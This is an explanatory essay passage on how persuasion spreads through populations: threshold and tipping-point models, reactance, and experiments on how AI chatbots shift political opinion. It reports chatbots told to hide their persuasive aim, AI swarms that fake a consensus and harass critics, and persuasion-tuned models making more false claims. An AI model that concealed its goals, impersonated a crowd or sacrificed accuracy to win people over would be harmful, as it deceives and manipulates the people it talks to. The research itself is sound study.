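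Statisticians often model shifts in a population with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. In such a model, a push of a given size always multiplies the odds by the same number. A push that takes the level from 50% to 70% raises the odds from 1 to 7/3, multiplying them by about 2.33. At 90%, the odds are 9, and the same push raises them to 21, which is a level of only 95.5%. Starting from 70%, five more pushes of this size bring the level to 84.5%, 92.7%, 96.7%, 98.6% and 99.4%, so reaching 99% takes more than four.

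In this model, the gain in percentage points shrinks at high levels because fewer people are left to convert. Those who hold out longest are not especially hard to convert. The push that raises the level from 50% to 70% converts 40% of the people not yet responding, and the push from 90% to 95.5% converts 55% of them. In a real population, the people who are left may also be more resistant.

### Trying again

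Suppose an attempt succeeds with 60% of people, and each later attempt succeeds with 60% of those still resisting. After five attempts, 0.4⁵ of the population, or about 1%, would still be resisting. Now suppose that a quarter of the population never responds, and that each attempt succeeds with 80% of the others who are still resisting. The first attempt again succeeds with 60% of the population, but later attempts add much less.

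| Number of attempts | Level if everyone can be moved | Level if a quarter are immovable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |

Only repeated attempts can show which kind of population it is. Asch's line experiments fit the right-hand column better. The error rate was 36.8%. If every participant had had that same chance of conforming on each trial, regardless of their earlier answers, only 10% would have got through five trials without conforming, and even fewer through a whole session. About a quarter of participants got through a whole session without conforming.

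Reminders show a similar pattern. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2021) summarises two trials of text messages about COVID vaccination at a health system in Los Angeles. The first included more than 110,000 patients, and the second more than 90,000 who had not booked a first dose eight days later. The first text raised the vaccination rate by 3.6 percentage points and the second by 1.1. If everyone read the texts, the persuasion rate fell from about 4% to about 1%. The patients who remained were harder to move, though the second text was still worth sending because it cost almost nothing.

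### Converts who lapse

A campaign can also stall because it loses people as fast as it wins them. Suppose that each month 10% of the unconverted convert and 5% of converts lapse. In a population of 1,000, the number of converts levels off at about 667, or 67%, because about 33 people then convert each month and about 33 lapse. The campaign stalls there even though everyone in the population can be converted. Starting from zero, the share of converts reaches 57% after a year and 65% after two.

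Either doubling the conversion rate to 20% or halving the lapse rate to 2.5% would raise the final level to 80%. A campaign that is already good at winning people over may therefore find it cheaper to keep them than to convert more. With a monthly lapse rate of 5%, even converting every unconverted person each month would raise the level to only about 95%. Actual lapse rates can be much higher, since only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with an AI model remained after a month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

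### When everyone has to comply

Persuading 90% of people would be an excellent result for an advertiser, but it may not be enough for a plot that depends on ten officials keeping quiet. If each official has a 90% chance of keeping quiet and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 officials, it is about 12%. For a 95% chance that all ten keep quiet, each would need about a 99.5% chance of doing so.

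People who know each other rarely decide independently, which can make unanimity more likely. If all ten officials always did the same thing, there would be a 90% chance that they all kept quiet. Someone who needs unanimity has reason to choose people who will stick together, or to rely on fewer people.

### Arguing back

People with firm opinions take more persuasion because they start further from the point at which they would change their minds. They also resist persuasion. One form of resistance is what psychologists call *counter-arguing*, thinking up objections to a message while reading or hearing it. People do this more when they dislike the conclusion or learn that someone is trying to persuade them.

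*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the effect of that knowledge on 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

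Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group with no label, 13.1 in the group with the AI label and 6.3 in the group that saw the instructions. The AI label probably made no difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Participants who saw the instructions reported about half a point more counter-arguing on a seven-point scale and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label.

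This suggests that people resisted by thinking harder about the arguments. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counter-arguing only after measuring the change in opinion, so they can't show that one caused the other. They also chose policies on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade, but the effect of seeing the instructions did not depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

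### Are people gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that mass persuasion is so difficult because people have mental mechanisms of "open vigilance", which use many cues to guard against harmful beliefs while leaving people open to good evidence. According to a University of New England notice for one of his talks, his examples of failed mass persuasion range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. German radio propaganda fits his account only in part, since it did move listeners who were already inclined to agree.

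Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The chatbot experiment gives some support to both sides. People were much harder to persuade once they knew the chatbot's instructions, as Mercier would expect. But the researchers had told every participant that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the group with no label had a strong hint about the motive, and they still moved twice as far as those who read the instructions. A persuader can weaken people's vigilance by keeping its methods hidden.

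### Reactance

People sometimes resist because they dislike being told what to do, whatever they think of the advice. *Reactance* is the anger and hostile thinking people experience when something threatens their freedom to choose, and it gives them a reason to do the opposite.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies of how a message's wording affects reactance. Wording that threatens people's freedom, such as "you must", raised reactance compared with gentler wording. The correlation was 0.20, so wording accounted for about 4% of the variation in reactance. Threatening wording also correlated with anger, at 0.21, and angrier people were less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. If the wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion would be the product of those two figures, about −0.05. A message that would otherwise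 persuade half its audience would then persuade roughly 45%. This rough calculation suggests that reactance explains only a small part of why people resist ordinary messages.

Reminding people that they are free to refuse a request can make them more likely to comply. In one common test, a stranger asks for bus fare and adds, "but you are free to refuse." *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* combined 52 studies of 28,759 people and found that such phrases raised compliance by an average of 0.44 SD, with the strongest effects face to face. That is close to the average effect of nudges before correction for publication bias, which may inflate this estimate too.

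*Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey and three experiments in the United States. People were more willing to be vaccinated against COVID when they considered a requirement than when they considered a free choice, even if they were especially prone to reactance. During the pandemic, many officials had feared that a requirement would provoke so much reactance that fewer people would get vaccinated.

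But a requirement can have drawbacks that such a comparison misses. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found that in Germany and the United States, anger at a COVID vaccine mandate could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. In *Reactance revisited*, people who felt more reactance were more determined to avoid the COVID vaccine and to take part in activism, and both links were stronger under a mandate. A requirement may raise overall vaccination while making the remaining opponents more determined. These findings are all based on what people said they would do, not on whether they got vaccinated.

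### Rival messages

Even a person who accepts a message may soon hear the other side. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of hearing an opposing message. They asked 2,167 Americans what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, showed them one or more messages, and then asked again. One message was a pie chart saying that 97% of climate scientists agree. The opposing message came from a real petition, which claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed a statement saying there was no evidence of catastrophic warming.

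| What participants saw | Average change in estimate (points) |
|---|---|
| A neutral word puzzle | +0.4 |
| Pie chart | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Pie chart, then petition | −0.5 |
| Pie chart, short warning about misleading campaigns, then petition | +6.5 |
| Pie chart, warning and detailed rebuttal, then petition | +12.7 |

When people saw the petition after the pie chart, it lowered their estimates by about 20 points, which cancelled the pie chart's whole gain. It lowered estimates by only 9 points when people saw it alone, so if the two effects had simply added up, people who saw both would have raised their estimates by about 11 points. The petition may have had a larger effect after the pie chart because estimates that had just risen had further to fall.

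The last two rows test "inoculation", which means warning people about a misleading argument and rebutting it before they hear it. A smaller replication, also called *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change*, had 792 participants. It again found that telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimates of it, but it did not confirm that adding an inoculation protected them better than the consensus message alone.

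Van der Linden and colleagues describe the pattern as strikingly similar across political parties, but Republicans' estimates fell further when the petition followed the pie chart. The pie chart alone raised their estimates by 23.0 points, compared with 15.8 for Democrats. With the petition added, Republicans ended up 8.0 points below where they had started, while Democrats and independents ended up slightly above. Each group had only about 65 Republicans, so their figures are imprecise, but they suggest that political identity can affect how people respond to the reply more than how they respond to the original message.

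Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood followed people for longer in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022). They randomly varied what Americans read about climate change over four rounds of surveys, the last with 2,898 people. Science articles made people's beliefs more accurate, but the gains faded, and articles casting doubt on the science erased nearly all that remained. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to reject the scientific consensus after reading sceptical opinion articles, according to GW Today's *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*. An opponent who keeps publishing such articles therefore raises the lapse rate, so it takes more persuasion just to keep the level where it is.

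### Immovable by one method, movable by another

The model in which a quarter of the population is immovable has a serious weakness, because people who don't respond to one method may respond to another. Someone who ignores every leaflet about pensions may stay in a pension plan because it is the default, and someone who resists a stranger's order may give in to a friend.

Suppose each of three methods leaves a quarter of the population unmoved. If a person's resistance to one method is unrelated to their resistance to the others, using all three leaves only about 1.6% unmoved. If the same people resist all three, 25% remain unmoved. Knowing how well each method works by itself isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

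Some evidence suggests that people who have resisted one kind of persuasion remain open to another. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined people who believed a conspiracy theory and discussed it with an AI model. Those who had already heard many counterarguments and talked about the belief with people who disagreed changed their minds about as much as everyone else. The data were about 12 times as likely if previous exposure made no difference as if it did. But the measure of exposure used only two questions, both about what people remembered, and the effect may depend on whether the AI offers evidence the person has never heard.

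Adding a second method does not always help, however. In the first vaccination trial in Los Angeles, some patients also got a video meant to address their doubts about the vaccine, but it did not increase the effect of the text message. The text could help people who wanted the vaccine and had not yet booked it, but the video evidently did little to persuade those who did not want it.

### What a law can do that persuasion can't

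Seat belt use in Britain shows how much a law can change the behaviour of people whom persuasion hasn't moved. Mackay's *Seat Belt Use Under Voluntary and Mandatory Conditions* reports that about 30% of people wore belts in the 1970s, when it was voluntary. Education campaigns achieved no more than 30% to 40%. A law requiring drivers and front-seat passengers to wear belts took effect on 31 January 1983. According to Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, observers at 55 sites found that 50% of drivers wore belts in January, 93% in February and 95% in March.

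There was no control group, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have caused a rise of 43 points in a month. In the log-odds model, that rise equals about three pushes at once. By the persuasion-rate formula, the law got 86% of the drivers who had not been wearing belts in January to wear them, assuming they would not have done so without it. Many of these drivers had presumably ignored years of advice.

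Compliance also lasted. A minister told Parliament that seat belt use was about 94% over the law's first five months (Hansard). Forty years later, the Department for Transport's *Seatbelt wearing rates* (2024) put it at 99.1% among car drivers in England, although observers had changed their methods several times. Drivers who lapse are still subject to the law on their next trip, unlike people who forget an advertisement and may never see another.

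The law also works on people who disagree with it. In the government's latest attitudes survey, 12% of people agreed that wearing a belt is not important on journeys of under 15 minutes. Most people who think this seem to wear one anyway. Buckling up takes a couple of seconds, and a police officer can see whether a driver has done it. People would probably comply less with a law that demanded more of them, or that regulated something nobody else could see, such as their private beliefs.

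Fear of the police explains only part of seat belt use. In some American states, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. In the rest, they can enforce the rule only after stopping the driver for something else, or there is no rule for adults. Belt use was 91.9% in the stricter states and 88.7% in the rest, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025*, a report by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. Habit, or belief that belts save lives, must account for much of the use in the less strict states. The states also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of stricter enforcement.

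A technical restriction can work without police or fines. If a car won't start until the driver buckles up, the driver can't forget or decide not to bother. A few people may still find a way around it, such as fastening the belt behind them. These restrictions work best when few people care enough to get around them. For example, students in Beijing who were given free software to bypass censorship hardly used it to read foreign news.

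The last few people to change can account for a large share of the deaths. Only 0.9% of car drivers in the English survey were unbelted, but among car occupants killed between 2018 and 2022 whose belt use was known, 24% were unbelted. This is partly because people without belts are more likely to die in a crash. But the holdouts also seem to differ from others in when and how they travel. Of those killed between 8pm and 6am, 41% were unbelted, compared with 16% at other times.

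## How a partial shift can spread through a group

A person who has ignored every message about a cause may still join in once enough other people have joined. The Rwandan broadcasts and Facebook's voting message both seem to have had much of their effect through the audience's neighbours and friends. Someone trying to shift a population may therefore not need to persuade most of it directly, if the first few converts bring in the others.

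### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out when a partial shift will spread through a group. He defined a person's *threshold* as the share of the group that must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. A few people have a threshold of zero and would riot alone, while others would join only if nearly everyone else had.

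In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1, two are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

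If a share r of the crowd is rioting, the share rioting a moment later is F(r), the share of people with a threshold of r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. F(1%) is 2% in the first crowd, so the riot grows, but 1% in the second, so it stops.

| Crowd of 100 people | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|
| First crowd: thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| Second crowd: thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
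| Second crowd, after a campaign lowers the 90 highest thresholds by 5 | 1 |
| Second crowd, after a campaign gets one more person to riot regardless | 100 |

The last two rows apply Granovetter's rule to two imaginary campaigns. The first makes 90 people more willing to riot, which would look like a success in a survey, but nobody behaves differently. The second persuades one person, and the other 98 follow.

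Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened their spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

A small change in the crowd can prevent a riot of all 100 people, however. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random from a large city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99. Some crowds will have nobody willing to start, and others will have nobody willing to go second. Granovetter calculated that just over half the crowds would end up with one rioter or none. People also pay more attention to friends than to strangers. In computer simulations that added friendships to the first crowd, the most common result was usually a single rioter.

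### How large a minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many committed people it takes to change what a group does. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Both earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different one.

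Confederates always failed to spread the new name when they made up 21% of a group or less, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using it at the end. They always succeeded at 25% or more, with at least 72% uptake. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the one that failed.

A quarter of a group can convert the rest because people choose a name based on what their recent partners used. Suppose each person remembers their last 12 partners, which is close to what Centola and colleagues estimated, and switches if at least seven of them used the new name. If 15% of the group are confederates and nobody else has switched, the chance that a person's last 12 partners include at least seven confederates is about one in 1,500. If 25% are confederates, the chance is about one in 70. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.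 When the minority is too small, the few converts keep meeting people who use the old name, and they switch back.

Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal figure, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Their participants had a financial reason to match their partners, but nobody's income or identity depended on which name won, and no organised group defended the old one. In the researchers' simulations, a bias towards the old convention only slightly raised the size of the minority needed to overturn it. But political opponents also recruit for their own side and may punish people who switch.

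The result applies best to things worth doing mainly because others do them, such as using a particular word or messaging app. Voters in a secret ballot gain much less by voting as their neighbours do.

### Why cascades are hard to aim

A *cascade* is a chain of choices in which each person's choice prompts others to make the same one. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how predictable cascades are, using a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", and these participants also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started at zero, so the same market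 could develop eight times.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose alone. The winners also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose alone. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Since every world had the same songs and the same kind of listener, better market research could not have removed this uncertainty.

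An influencer might try to fake the early popularity that starts a cascade. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants download counts that reversed the true ranking of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not keep the reversed order. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes one way a market can recover. If enough people choose a better option that looks unpopular, their choices give others a reason to do the same.

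Even one fake vote can have a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake vote. An up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. That bias persisted over five months, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*. Fake down-votes had no such effect because other readers corrected them.

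Cascades can therefore multiply the effect of an influencer's effort, but the influencer has little control over where a cascade starts or which outcome it leads to. If each attempt has a 10% chance of starting a cascade, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of starting at least one. Those odds may be good enough for someone who wants unrest anywhere, but they are much less useful to someone who needs a particular candidate to win on a particular day.

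### Accounts that simulate a majority

AI could make such attempts cheaper, and it could also create fake participants. People with thresholds respond to the number of others they see taking part, so a convincing fake participant counts as much as a real one. In Granovetter's second crowd, one fake rioter would draw in the 99 people who otherwise stayed out.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI-run accounts could create a "synthetic consensus" in public debate. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could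 look like many people who had reached the same opinion independently.

Agreement is much better evidence when people have made up their minds independently. A thousand online recommendations for a doctor are worth no more than one person's opinion if that person runs all the accounts.

To change what a population does, a swarm would have to succeed at several steps. Its accounts would have to pass as separate people and avoid detection. They would then have to get into the right communities and attract enough attention to look like a majority. Readers would have to believe that majority was real and change what they say or do because of it. For a wider effect, the change would have to spread to people who never saw the accounts. The losses at each step compound, as they do in an ordinary campaign.

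If the threshold of roughly a quarter in Centola's experiment applied online, fake accounts would need to number one for every three real members of a community. That means 1,000 accounts in a forum of 3,000 people, but 10 million in a country of 30 million. Fewer might be enough if they posted constantly. But more might be needed because social media users can scroll past a post, whereas Centola's participants had to respond to every partner and lost money when they failed to match.

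Real users can also disagree in public, and in Asch's experiments, giving participants a single ally removed most of the group's influence. A swarm of AI personas might prevent such disagreement by driving critics away. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of these personas could harass a journalist or politician while looking like a spontaneous crowd.

They present these harms as conditional. Known AI influence operations have had little success so far. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgement while AI translates and produces content in volume.

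Their paper focuses on Mali and Ethiopia. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that only 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those who are online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, and radio talk shows draw on online posts. Radio listeners could then hear a false consensus without the clues that might have exposed it online. Reporters and election monitors might also mistake it for national opinion.

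### What an invented majority does to real opinion

According to the University of Passau, Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl found in an experiment that even a few forged comments can change what readers think other people believe. They also tested three ways of warning readers beforehand, but only one worked, and only for a short time. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2021), Zerback, Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle examined how forged pro-Russian comments affected the political opinions of 2,353 people. Dolan (2019) reports in *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* that blog comments changed how much agreement readers perceived, which could in turn influence their beliefs about climate change.

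A false impression of public opinion may affect behaviour even if nobody changes their mind. Where people hide their views for fear of how others will react, as Kuran describes, a majority could keep quiet because its members have been misled into thinking they are outnumbered.

AI agents can create some group pressure even when people know they are talking to machines. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents, keeping the content of the discussion the same. When the agents disagreed with participants, those facing three agents moved towards the agents' position by about half a point on average, while those facing one moved slightly away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one, although participants felt more pressure to agree with five.

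Song and colleagues suggest that five agents provoked reactance, or resistance to feeling pressured. Participants did not find a larger group of agents more informative, perhaps because they assumed that all the agents drew on the same system. A swarm of apparently human accounts would be designed to prevent that assumption. But with only about 30 participants in each condition, the difference between three agents and five may be due to chance.

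In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 participants each talk with three AI agents, and varied whether the agents agreed with each other. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three opposed the participant. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination and became more attached to their original view. The main comparison counted movement in either direction, so it doesn't show how far participants moved toward the agents' view.

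In a third experiment, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents had to develop a shared description of an abstract shape. The experiment paired members of each group at random for 40 rounds. After each round, each partner saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. When one member in eight was an agent, the final descriptions were 8.0% more alike than in an all-human group. When a third were agents, the descriptions were 23.1% less alike. When three quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Words such as "triangle" and "square" dominated, whereas groups led by humans used words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

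A third of the group would have been more than enough for Centola's confederates to take over, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a minority of that size mostly caused confusion. The tasks differed, though, in that Chen's agents had no established convention to overturn and had not been told to win. When Chen and colleagues told them to stick more firmly to their own wording, they had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed even less.

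On a real platform, a small signal from a bot had little effect. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users awards from accounts that looked either human or openly automated. Each award came with a short message praising the user's post or explaining that it had won a lottery. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make recipients more active over the next 12 hours, and their new posts had no more impact on other users. Recipients of a bot's lottery award posted less than the control group, but this was one of many comparisons and may be due to chance. A single award from a stranger is a far weaker signal than an apparent majority, and the bots did not try to hold a conversation.

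## What a conversation with an AI changes

The Reddit bots left one short message each and never replied. AI models have much more influence when they can argue with one person for several minutes. Researchers have run such conversations with tens of thousands of people, mostly in Britain and the United States, and measured how much opinions change and how much of the change lasts.

### The standard experiment

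In most of these experiments, a participant rates agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanges typed messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with a model about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

The control group is necessary because ratings can change without any persuasion. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, every participant had named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated it at 50 or more. Belief then fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory with a model, and by 1.4 points among those who chatted with it about pets, firefighters or the American medical system. A small fall like the second usually occurs when researchers select people for their high ratings and then ask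 them again.

These are points on a scale, not shares of people who changed sides. After the 14.6-point fall, 23.1% of the believers who had started above 50 had dropped below 50. Participants started at about 81 on average, so someone could move a long way and still lean towards believing the theory.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, applied this design to 19 models and 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged across its versions, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

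### What makes a model more persuasive

The same study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of 12 or more drafts, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sending the most promising of 12 or more drafts, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
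| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word text | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word text | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of freely available models the same further training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1), which outsiders believe to be much larger.

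An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, of the same size, moved opinion by only 8.6 points. The two versions differed in their *post-training*, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text. In a direct comparison, the gap between them was 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that a model would need more than a hundred times as much computing power to gain that much from size alone.

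The researchers also trained models specifically to change political opinions, which OpenAI is not known to have done with GPT-4o. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. According to an early version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone with limited resources could therefore build a persuader as good as a leading company's model from a few months earlier. Commercial models gained less from the method, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so choosing the best one made less difference.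 Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no detectable added effect.

A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The simple instruction worked better than some techniques that psychologists favour, including deep canvassing (the style of conversation that volunteers used on Miami doorsteps) and moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds). These techniques may still work well for human persuaders, because people may not believe that an AI empathises with them.

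The advantage of conversation over written text is harder to interpret, because seven exchanges contain far more material than a 200-word message and the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of going back and forth. In *Just the Facts*, a single message responding to the participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Conversation probably helps, but much of its advantage may come from giving people more material that answers their particular doubts.

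The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Those people have more room to move, so the average over everyone understates how far a model can move them.

### Persuasive models make more false claims

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A model with access to web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. The researchers had first confirmed that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The same instructions lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

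The most persuasive combinations produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one in an average conversation.

False claims do not seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on the study, offers another explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

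A conversation with an AI complicates the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation, so a conversation full of factual claims can be manipulative even though it looks like rational persuasion. A model can misrepresent information without being told to deceive, and someone reading its replies as they arrive has little chance to check them.

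### Voters in three countries

People may be easier to persuade on policy questions, because many have never thought hard about them. They hold firmer views about which candidate to vote for, which Hause Lin and colleagues studied in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, then talked with a model that argued for one of the candidates.

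*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that models arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while models arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports effects above 10 points in Massachusetts, which was voting on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs.

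The small American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation for why late campaigning achieves so little. By the autumn of 2024, Americans had heard about both Trump and Harris for years, so they had little new to learn from a model. Most people in Massachusetts probably knew less about psychedelics. But Canadians and Poles had also heard plenty about their candidates, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

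Waldron reports that even 3.9 points is roughly four times the effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because a conversation takes much more of a voter's time than an advertisement does. It is also based on how people rated the candidates, and nobody checked how they later voted.

As in the *Science* study, facts were important. The models were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai see this as a sign that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models have learned.

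Participants in these experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people moved half as far when they could read the chatbot's instructions, but those instructions told it to conceal its goal, which may have put people off more than the goal itself. *Just the Facts* found an effect of 9.1 points when participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 points without the warning. That difference could be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a much larger reduction.

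People do not seem to be persuaded simply because they regard AI as an authority. Across three experiments on conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even those with fairly low trust shifted by 10.7 points. Waldron describes an experiment in which the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

### A contest with debaters and canvassers

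This evidence doesn't show whether a skilled human could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Participants rated one of ten UK policies, then chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the policy conversations, all the models received the instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study, which were to use facts and evidence.

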